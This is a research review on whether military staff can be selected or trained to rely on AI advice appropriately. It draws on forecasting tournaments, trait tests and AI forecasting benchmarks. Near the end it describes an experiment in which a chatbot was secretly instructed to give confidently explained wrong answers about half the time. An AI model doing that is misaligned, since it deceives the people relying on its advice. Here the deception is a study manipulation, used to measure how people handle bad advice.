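# Selecting or training military staff for calibrated reliance on AI advice

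## What does it mean to rely on AI advice well, and which traits are in question?

Before an AI system's assessment reaches the commander, a military staff officer must accept, adjust or reject it. The assessment might be, for instance, that an enemy brigade will cross a river within 48 hours. Calibrated reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the officer can tell the difference. People differ in how well they do this, and a military that wants to improve it can select officers who are already good at it or train the ones it has. The choice depends on whether testable psychological traits, such as openness to contrary evidence and skill with numbers, predict good use of advice, and on how much practice with feedback improves it.

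Overriding advice means giving a final answer that differs from it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Most researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for calibrated reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on it and distinguished it from trust, which is an attitude, and from plain reliance, which is just how often people follow a system's advice. An officer who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without having shown any ability to notice the system's errors.

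Research on confidence supplies two more terms, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a person who reports 75% confidence over many answers, and whose calibration is optimal if 75% of them are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell right from wrong answers or advice, whatever one's overall level of confidence or trust. Psychologists often call it sensitivity, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that forecasting researchers also call it resolution. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes about confidence in general. For example, an officer who puts 70% confidence on every assessment from a system that is right 70% of the time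 has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results* is a feedback sheet for one volunteer in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The volunteer answered 35 true/false questions about world affairs and rated their confidence in the answers. Their average confidence was 74%, but 86% of their answers were correct, so they were underconfident by 12 points. Their confidence averaged 76% on correct answers and 60% on incorrect ones. This 16-point gap was the sheet's measure of discrimination, and the average forecaster's gap was 10 points. Forecasts of future events are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

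### How experiments measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) traces this design to older research on human advisers, where the person deciding was called the "judge" and the design a "judge-advisor system". Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design, and 20 had lay people or crowd workers as participants. The first answer shows whether the advice changed anything. If participants see the advice from the start, a correct final answer may come from good judgment about the advice, or the advice may simply have matched what they already thought.

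Some measures record only how much people change their answers after seeing AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. An officer who first counts 40 vehicles, reads an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. Whether that was wise depends on the true number of vehicles, which isn't part of the weight of advice.

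Measuring calibrated reliance therefore takes two rates: the share of right advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they overrode. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, showing them from the start advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Because there were only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always produced the correct one, yet these participants were right only 61.8% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice. A richer display, with separate assessments and explanations, raised the score to 66.9% by making people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong. They followed more of the right advice (77.4%) but overrode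 less of the wrong advice (35.4%), and showed no sign of being better at telling the two apart.

Reliance rates depend on which cases a study counts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. It counted only cases where the person's own answer conflicted with the AI's. In those cases, people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. The 34% is far below the car buyers' 67.8%, but the car study also counted advice that people would have agreed with anyway.

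### Two officers and one AI system

Suppose an AI system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Officer A follows 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Officer B follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Suppose also that an officer who rejects right advice always gets the answer wrong, and that one who rejects wrong advice gets it right 60% of the time, since staff questions usually have more than two possible answers.

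Officer A gets 76 right answers by following right advice and another 2.4 by overriding 4 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice, for a total of 78.4. Officer B gets 72 by following right advice and another 6 by overriding 10 of the wrong pieces, for a total of 78.0. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker system that is right 60 times in 100.

| Who decides | Correct answers if 80 of 100 pieces are right | Correct answers if 60 of 100 pieces are right |
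|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 78.4 | 61.8 |
| Officer B | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| Someone who follows everything | 80 | 60 |

Both officers would have done better to accept everything the stronger system produced. With the weaker system, B clearly does better than A. B outperforms A when the system is right less than about 78% of the time, and A outperforms B above that. B beats blind following only when the system is right less than 75% of the time. A military therefore cannot judge which officer relies on AI better without specifying the system, and an officer who suited last year's system may be too suspicious of its successor.

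B's problem is too much scepticism for the better system, not a lack of skill. Berger and colleagues use a method from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick signals out of noise, to separate discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, from a general readiness to accept advice. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right advice followed, F is the share of wrong advice followed, and z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Readiness to accept is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and lower values mean greater readiness. Officer A has a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24. Officer B has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64, so B discriminates better but accepts advice less readily. If B kept the same discrimination but accepted advice readily enough to follow 98% of the right advice, B would also follow about 78% of the wrong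 advice. B's score with the better system would then be 81.0, higher than A's score and the score from following all the advice.

The data show the same split. In one of the ten datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They were still reluctant to accept its advice, and Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more of it would have helped a good deal. When judging sentiment in book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, and they could have improved by better discriminating between good and bad advice.

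Calibration matters when the officer decides whether to override the advice, because that decision depends on how likely they think the advice is to be right. If that chance is p, then on the assumptions above, following the advice gives a correct answer with probability p, and overriding it gives one with probability 0.6 × (1 − p). Overriding is therefore better only when p is below 37.5%. The threshold is lower than 50% because an officer who rejects the advice still has to find the right answer. An officer who gives advice a 30% chance of being right when such advice is right 50% of the time will override too often, however well they rank good advice above bad.

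### The traits and their tests

Five traits are in question. Psychologists measure actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition with self-report questionnaires. They measure cognitive reflection, numeracy and fluid intelligence with problems that have right answers.

**Actively open-minded thinking** (AOT) is the disposition to look for and fairly weigh evidence against one's own view. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used a scale of seven statements, each rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Agreeing with "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" raises the score. "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" is scored in reverse, so a rating of 2 becomes a 6. Other versions are longer, such as the 13-item scale that Stanovich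 and Toplak presented in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) after 25 years of work on the concept. Their definition of AOT also includes a willingness to put off a conclusion.

Stanovich and Toplak also found a flaw in their own earlier items. Many short AOT scales rely on the word "belief". A religious respondent may read it as faith in God, while a secular one may think of something as trivial as which shop has the better deli counter, which is much easier to say they would revise. They report that in one study, changing "belief" to "opinion" weakened the correlation between AOT and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. A research team can tolerate this problem, but an employer who used the older wording to choose staff would be marking down religious candidates partly for how they read a word.

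**Need for cognition** is self-reported enjoyment of effortful thinking. People rate statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The Good Judgment Project scored its forecasters on it from 1 to 7, and their average was 5.86, which leaves little room at the top of the scale. Someone may enjoy effortful thinking without being good at it.

**Cognitive reflection** is the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first answer that comes to mind. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to measure it, with scores from 0 to 3. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. A plausible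 but wrong AI recommendation resembles the 10-cent answer because it comes first, looks fine and needs checking. This resemblance is only a reason to investigate whether the CRT predicts who relies on AI advice well. The tempting answer in the CRT is always wrong, whereas advice from a good AI system is usually right, so a person who resisted it every time would do badly.

**Numeracy** is skill with numbers, risks and probabilities. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test because educated people were getting nearly everything right on older tests. In a sample of 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, the average score was 9.7 out of 11 on an established test and 1.6 out of 4 on the new one. One item describes a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any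 other mushroom has a 5% chance. The question is how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the answer is 50%. An officer has to reason the same way to judge how much a warning means, given how often the system warns without cause. The test's paper version is scored from 0 to 4. A computer version picks harder or easier questions as it goes along, asks only two or three, and gives a score from 1 to 4 in about three minutes.

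**Fluid intelligence** is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. MITRE (2016), a US research organisation, developed a set of reasoning tests with the Educational Testing Service, with funding from the US intelligence community's research agency. In its number series test, people see eight numbers and work out the ninth. An easy example would be 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 18, 24, 31, where the steps grow by one each time and the answer is 39. They have 30 minutes for 35 items, and their score depends on how many they solve. Matrix problems use shapes instead of numbers. In the version from *The international cognitive ability resource* (Condon and Revelle, 2014), eight shapes fill a three-by-three grid with one gap, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six choices, with no time limit. MITRE designed its tests for very able adults, which would suit a staff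 college, but its guide rules out using them to select personnel.

The distinction between questionnaires and tests matters because it is easier to fake a good answer on an AOT scale, where anyone can see which answer looks good, than to solve a number series. This distinction does not quite match the one between what people can do and how they tend to think. Stanovich and Toplak treat intelligence as a capacity and AOT as a disposition. The CRT is a test, but it depends on both, since a person needs the inclination to check the intuitive answer of 10 cents and enough arithmetic to reach the correct answer of 5.

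Scores on these measures overlap modestly. Among the 183 people in the first study by Haran and colleagues, AOT had a correlation of 0.30 with the CRT and 0.36 with need for cognition. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on one will also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation of this size is weak evidence for a decision about a single officer, but it can add up over hundreds of appointments, depending on how strongly the test predicts later performance (its validity) and what share of candidates the military takes (the selection ratio).

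### Selection and training

Selection assumes that differences between people last. A test must help predict how an officer will handle advice two years later, after a change of post and perhaps of AI system. This assumption is most plausible for traits that psychologists regard as stable, and Cau and Spano describe need for cognition as one of these. It is less plausible for AOT, which Haran and colleagues suggest may be teachable, citing an eight-month course in decision making, with exercises and feedback, that improved students' thinking. Selection also assumes that the trait matters on the job and that the military has enough candidates to turn some away.

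Training can work only if the skill can improve in the time a staff can spare. In feedback training, people practise making judgments and learn how accurate and well calibrated those judgments were. In one experiment, *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence and then found out whether it had been right. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy, discrimination and calibration all improved. In the computer model fitted to these results, people adjust both their baseline trust in the AI and how much weight they give its confidence. That fits the case of officer B, who needed a different level of trust more than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. It also suggests that some apparent differences in character may be differences in experience with a particular system.

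The assumptions are compatible, since people can improve at a skill with practice and still rank in the same order. A screening test remains as useful as before if feedback improves everyone by the same amount, because the differences between people remain. If the weakest improve the most, those differences shrink, and a staff that trains everyone may have little reason to screen.

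## Do these traits predict who forecasts accurately?

These traits predict forecasting accuracy, but weakly, with correlations mostly between 0 and 0.3. A person's record on earlier forecasts soon becomes a better guide. Much of the best evidence on the traits comes from forecasting because researchers can score forecasts against what happened, and have done so for hundreds of people at a time. Forecasting is also close to staff work, which includes predictions such as "the brigade will cross within 48 hours".

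### Open-mindedness and the search for information

Haran and colleagues ran three online studies that compared AOT with need for cognition, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and maximizing (holding out for the best option). In one, 183 people saw a jumble of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds. They said which kind was most common and gave a range they were 80% sure contained the total. Before answering, they could look again as often as they liked.

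People with higher AOT scores looked more often, and people who looked more often gave more accurate answers. Of the four traits, only AOT predicted accuracy. It correlated at about 0.18 with picking the most common object and about 0.28 with giving a range that contained the total. Participants also took the CRT, which did not predict either.

The researchers then had another 220 people do the same task, but each saw the objects exactly two, five or eight times instead of choosing how often to look. No trait predicted accuracy in this version, which suggests that open-minded people had done better by collecting more information, not by making better use of it. However, the task gave participants little chance to show the other half of AOT, weighing new evidence against an existing belief, because they had no earlier opinion about the balls.

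In the last study, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season. They could ask for up to ten facts about each game, such as the teams' records and injuries, but asked for only two on average. AOT again predicted how many facts people collected, but it predicted accuracy only in the six games that the team with the better record won, where the correlation was about 0.21. In the four upsets, people who collected more facts did worse, and the correlation between AOT and accuracy was −0.13, just short of statistical significance.

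Nobody knows in advance which games will be upsets, so the value of open-mindedness here depends on how often the available evidence favors the eventual winner. This is a concern for military use because an enemy who plants false reports is trying to make the evidence misleading, and these results give no reason to expect high scorers on AOT to detect the deception.

### The Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters

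In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament between university research groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012, and could revise their forecasts until the question closed. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before forecasting.

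In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 volunteers who took part in the tournament for two years and 199 questions. They summed the squared errors across all possible outcomes, so their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a yes/no forecast scores twice what it would on the 0-to-1 version. The average volunteer scored 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.53.

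Some people consistently forecast better than others. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the rest of the two years, the groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Selection depends on lasting differences like this, whether or not a psychological test can detect them.

The test scores predicted accuracy to some extent. Mellers and colleagues found correlations with accuracy of 0.23 for matrix puzzles, which measure fluid intelligence, 0.15 for the CRT, 0.10 for AOT and 0.09 for numeracy. The signs are reversed here so that a positive correlation means greater accuracy. Scores on two current affairs quizzes had correlations of 0.18 and 0.20. The numeracy result is weak evidence about numeracy itself, because the test had three questions and between 86% and 93% of the volunteers got each one right.

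People's behaviour during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than any test they took beforehand. The correlation was 0.49 for the number of forecasts they made per question and 0.30 for the time they spent deliberating. Frequent updaters had an advantage partly because events get easier to predict as they approach. When the researchers analysed only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation with updating disappeared, but those with the other predictors remained strong.

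The advantage of intelligence also shrank over time. Scores on the matrix puzzles correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have partly made up for lower ability. If so, a reasoning test predicts job performance better in the first months than in the second year.

After each season, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, together in elite teams. It chose them only by their accuracy ranking over about nine months and more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). It did not select them for open-mindedness or for being "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big one. Self-rated foxiness was associated with better calibration in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, but it did not significantly predict accuracy in the tournament.

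About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which cites Tetlock's book. Some of this consistency may have come from their teammates, because superforecasters worked with other superforecasters, and Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between being on a team and accuracy. For forecasters in general, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next is 0.65 according to AI Impacts and about 0.45 according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. Even the lower figure is about twice the correlation between the best trait test and accuracy.

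### A second tournament, with better tests

In 2017 IARPA launched another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find ways of combining human judgment with machine models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to study how best to identify good forecasters early. For the first season, 1,939 volunteers took a set of tests that lasted 51 minutes on average. Only 559 of them went on to forecast, and the researchers analysed the 326 who made at least five forecasts. The 188 questions ran from March to November 2018 and covered topics such as the Mexican presidential election and the price of gold on a given day.

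The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions and used a different kind of forecaster. It recruited 547 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. The researchers also cut the tests from 106 items to 36. The table compares the results with those of the Good Judgment Project. For the second tournament, it uses a measure of accuracy that adjusts for how hard each question was and how early people forecast. Positive numbers mean higher scorers were more accurate.

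| Measure | Mellers and colleagues, 743 volunteers | Himmelstein and colleagues, 326 volunteers | Himmelstein and colleagues, 547 paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.23 | 0.10 | – |
| Number series | – | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| CRT | 0.15 | 0.22 | – |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| AOT | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Need for cognition | – | 0.17 | – |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
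| Education | – | 0.17 | −0.04 |

The tests of reasoning and numeracy predicted accuracy in all three groups. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy about as well as the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) among the 2018 volunteers, but barely predicted it among the paid workers.

One reason may be the quality of the questionnaire. Reliability is how consistently a test's items measure the same thing, normally on a scale from 0 to 1, and a test with low reliability cannot correlate strongly with anything. In the first season, reliability was 0.85 for need for cognition, 0.80 for the CRT, 0.73 for number series, 0.70 for numeracy, 0.64 for AOT, 0.56 for matrix puzzles and 0.44 for political knowledge. In the second season, the reliability of AOT fell to 0.24. By the standard formula, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.12. The actual correlation was 0.04, so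 poor measurement probably explains only part of the drop.

Himmelstein and colleagues also combined seven predictors from the first season (intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence about that knowledge, education, age and gender), which together explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education accounted for 44% of the explained part, intelligence for 21% and thinking style, which combined AOT with need for cognition, for 19%. In the second season the intake measures explained 11%, and education contributed nothing. Few of the paid workers had a degree, so their education varied little.

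### When a track record overtakes the tests

Accuracy itself was fairly stable in both seasons. Himmelstein and colleagues split the first season's questions into an earlier and a later half of 94 each. The correlation between people's accuracy in the two halves was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. Among the paid workers, who answered an average of 55 questions each instead of 14, it was 0.54 to 0.66.

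The tests are therefore most useful at the start, when nobody has a track record. To see how long this lasts, the researchers used the results of a growing number of earlier questions to predict accuracy on later ones. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the traits did in both seasons. At that point the volunteers had made an average of 36 forecasts each, and the paid workers 9.

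"Past performance" includes effort as well as accuracy. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was the most useful part of their record until about 40 questions had been resolved, after which past accuracy was. Among the paid workers, who all had to do a similar amount of work, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start. Some of the volunteers' apparent talent is therefore probably enthusiasm.

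The researchers then tested their predictions on questions that they had kept aside. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

| What the prediction used | Volunteers, last 64 questions | Paid workers, last 98 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intake measures only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 correctly places about 57 of every 100 people in the top or bottom half for forecasting accuracy, and a correlation of 0.55 does so for about 69. Adding the tests to a track record did not improve the predictions.

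A weak predictor can still be useful when many people's judgments are combined. Himmelstein and colleagues pooled the volunteers' forecasts into a single crowd forecast. With equal weights, its Brier score was 0.271. Giving more weight to people with better intake results improved the score to 0.239, and also using track records improved it only slightly more, to 0.236. The gain from intake results was much smaller among the paid workers, from 0.339 to 0.331. A headquarters that relies on one officer's judgment cannot average out that officer's mistakes this way.

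A military can learn more about who forecasts accurately from about 20 short-term questions with clear answers than from an hour of psychological tests. The Forecasting Proficiency Test, a later attempt to assess forecasting ability directly, is based on similar reasoning. But a forecasting record has to come from questions that resolve quickly, and many staff judgments never get a clear answer.

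### Do AOT, the CRT and numeracy add anything to intelligence?

Armed forces already test general ability, so a new test is useful only if it has incremental validity, meaning it predicts something the existing tests miss. The CRT and numeracy tests can add little because they overlap with intelligence tests. Mellers and colleagues treated them, along with the matrix puzzles, as measures of a single underlying ability. In the 2018 data, the combined score from four tests of reasoning and numeracy had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, and so did the CRT alone. The CRT is therefore a good, quick substitute for a longer reasoning test, but it would add little if candidates have already taken one.

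AOT overlaps less with intelligence, so it could add more to predictions of accuracy, but its own link with accuracy is weak. When Mellers and colleagues put intelligence, political knowledge, AOT, training and teamwork into one regression, intelligence and knowledge still predicted accuracy, but AOT did not. A more complex model that also included updating and deliberation gave AOT a small effect of its own. In that model, AOT did not improve accuracy through more frequent updating, although the findings of Haran and colleagues suggest it might.

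The correlations that Mellers and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how well combinations of tests predict accuracy. Matrix puzzles alone correlate with accuracy at 0.23. Adding AOT raises this to 0.24, and adding AOT, the CRT and numeracy together raises it to about 0.25. Adding just a current affairs quiz instead raises it to 0.29. People can study current affairs, so the most useful addition to an intelligence test in this group is also one of the easiest to teach.

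Atanasov and Himmelstein reached a similar result with 515 people who had forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project over four seasons. A combined score for fluid intelligence correlated 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.10 for AOT. Two free tests, the CRT and the Berlin Numeracy Test, together predicted accuracy as well (0.28) as the full set, which included commercial tests. People's ratings of their own expertise had zero correlation with accuracy.

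They then used a regression method that drops any predictor that does not improve the fit enough. When the data did not include past accuracy, the method kept intelligence, with a very small weight, and dropped AOT. The strongest predictor was how close a person's first forecasts were to those of the crowd. People who made many small revisions also did better. Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that anyone looking for open-minded forecasters should watch how often people update their forecasts and give less weight to their questionnaire answers.

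Some of the evidence favors AOT. In 2018 it predicted accuracy about as well as the CRT, and thinking style explained nearly as much as intelligence. Among the paid workers, AOT had almost no correlation with accuracy, yet Himmelstein and colleagues attributed to it about a quarter of what the intake measures explained. The AOT measure had a reliability of only 0.24, so neither figure deserves much weight. The tournaments support a small benefit from AOT at most, and a longer, more reliable questionnaire would be needed to show whether the benefit is larger.

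### What volunteers can and cannot show

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who chose to forecast, and they were not typical. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the CRT, about the same as MIT students, and 5.91 out of 7 on AOT. When nearly everyone scores high, scores vary little and their correlation with performance shrinks, an effect called range restriction. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would probably predict little.

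The size of the effect depends on how much less the volunteers' scores vary than those of the people a military wants to choose between. Suppose, as an illustration, that the volunteers' scores on the matrix puzzles were only 70% as spread out. The usual correction would then raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.32. A military whose candidates are as similar to each other as the volunteers were should not apply the correction.

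Both traits correlated more strongly with accuracy among the paid workers, at 0.30 rather than 0.18 for number series and 0.23 rather than 0.16 for numeracy. This may be because the paid workers were a less select group, or because they each answered about four times as many questions, which makes measured accuracy depend less on luck and so raises its correlation with other measures. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

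Of the 1,939 volunteers who took the tests in 2018, 71% never made a forecast, and the rest chose which questions to answer. The correlations therefore describe only people interested enough to stay, and do not show how well the tests would predict the work of staff who are posted to the job and must answer whatever the commander asks.

These correlations can help an employer choose between candidates, but they do not show that making someone more open-minded would make them forecast more accurately.

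### How AI forecasters compare

AI systems now forecast about as well as the people these tournaments picked out. The standard comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, in which AI systems answer 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half the questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. All the questions are about the future, so no system can have seen the answers in training. The scores are adjusted for question difficulty and use the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

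*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters led in autumn 2025 with a score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. If AI kept improving at the same rate, it would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

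Several AI systems likely matched superforecasters sooner than that, according to the institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and face new questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how the two groups would compare on the same questions, and the estimate becomes less certain as the time gap grows. This is a fair objection to calling the result an exact tie, but it does not suggest that AI is far behind. In spring 2026, before the announcement,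 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* still gave superforecasters a clear lead on questions from prediction platforms, with a score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated from a different set of scores that the very best human forecasters were slightly ahead and would lose their lead in about six months.

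A more important limit for military use is that AI systems' forecasts may be copied from a market. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives AI systems the current market forecast, and Bastani and colleagues found that several copied it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 527 forecasters had taken part by August 2026 and none had reliably beaten the market forecast they were given. The two that came closest were a version of Cassi and the superforecasters' median. A staff officer's question about an enemy brigade has no market price to copy, and the relevant reports may be secret or deliberately misleading. ForecastBench does not test AI systems or people under those conditions.

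Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. Whether a person improves on the AI's forecast depends on how accurate they are and whether they make different mistakes from the AI. Suppose an officer and an AI system both have a Brier score of 0.08, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their forecasts would give a score of 0.072, better than either alone. But if the officer's score were 0.12, the average would score about 0.089, so the staff would do better to use the AI's forecast unchanged.

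Most officers are not superforecasters, so many will be in the second position if these results carry over to military questions. They could still improve on the AI by changing only the forecasts that are probably wrong. To do that, they would need to tell good advice from bad, an ability that none of these tournaments measured.

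## Do the same traits predict who uses AI advice well?

The same traits only partly predict who uses AI advice well. Fluid intelligence and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) have the best evidence for predicting who overrides wrong AI advice, but that evidence comes from a handful of experiments, mostly with puzzles that a clever person can solve alone. People with a high need for cognition sometimes consult an AI less, and results are mixed on whether they are better at overriding its wrong advice. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) prefer algorithms to human advisers, but this doesn't show that they know when an algorithm is wrong. Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor, but people who trust AI more follow its advice more whether it is right or wrong.

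A trait that makes people consult an AI less, or accept less of its advice, helps them when the system is weak and hurts them when it is strong, as officers A and B showed. A trait that goes with being better at telling good advice from bad would be useful with either system.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested several traits at once in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants typed answers to seven CRT problems, each with a tempting wrong answer like the 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. For each problem, they could question a chatbot, ChatGPT running GPT-4o, as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each problem, made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short, confident explanation. Afterwards, participants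 rated their trust in AI on three items and their need for cognition on five, and took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. The others got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including the problems on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on slightly more than half the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

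By the measures used for the two officers, this is a discrimination (d′) of about 0.62 and a readiness to accept (c) of about −1.14, close to Officer A's. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, and people without a chatbot got more than half the problems wrong. Some of those counted as following wrong advice would have given the same answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before the chat, so, unlike Berger and colleagues, they could not exclude these cases.

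In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. A third experiment added payment and feedback. The table shows how the traits were related to behaviour, using odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of the behaviour change for someone one standard deviation higher on the trait. A ratio above 1 means that people higher on the trait were more likely to show the behaviour.

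| Trait | Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | Following its wrong answers once consulted (Study 1) | Following a wrong answer instead of correcting it (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 4.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.46 |

For example, someone who follows 80% of wrong answers has 4-to-1 odds of following any given one. The Study 1 results suggest that a similar person whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher would follow about 48%, and one whose trust was one standard deviation higher would follow about 93%.

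### Fluid intelligence

In Study 2, intelligence did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. This may not contradict the strong result for fluid intelligence in Study 1, because the Study 2 analysis combined right and wrong answers. If more intelligent people follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects cancel out.

Participants in Study 2 also barely told good advice from bad. Without a time limit, they followed 80.3% of the right answers they consulted and 74.6% of the wrong ones. With 30 seconds per problem, they followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, though time pressure had no statistically significant effect on the gap between the two rates. When a whole group is this poor at telling good advice from bad, there is little difference in skill for a trait to predict.

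The pooled analysis in the last column of the table covers only wrong answers that people had consulted. People followed 73.2% of these, overrode 19.7% and got the problem right, and overrode 7.1% but still got the problem wrong. More intelligent people were more likely to override a wrong answer and get the problem right.

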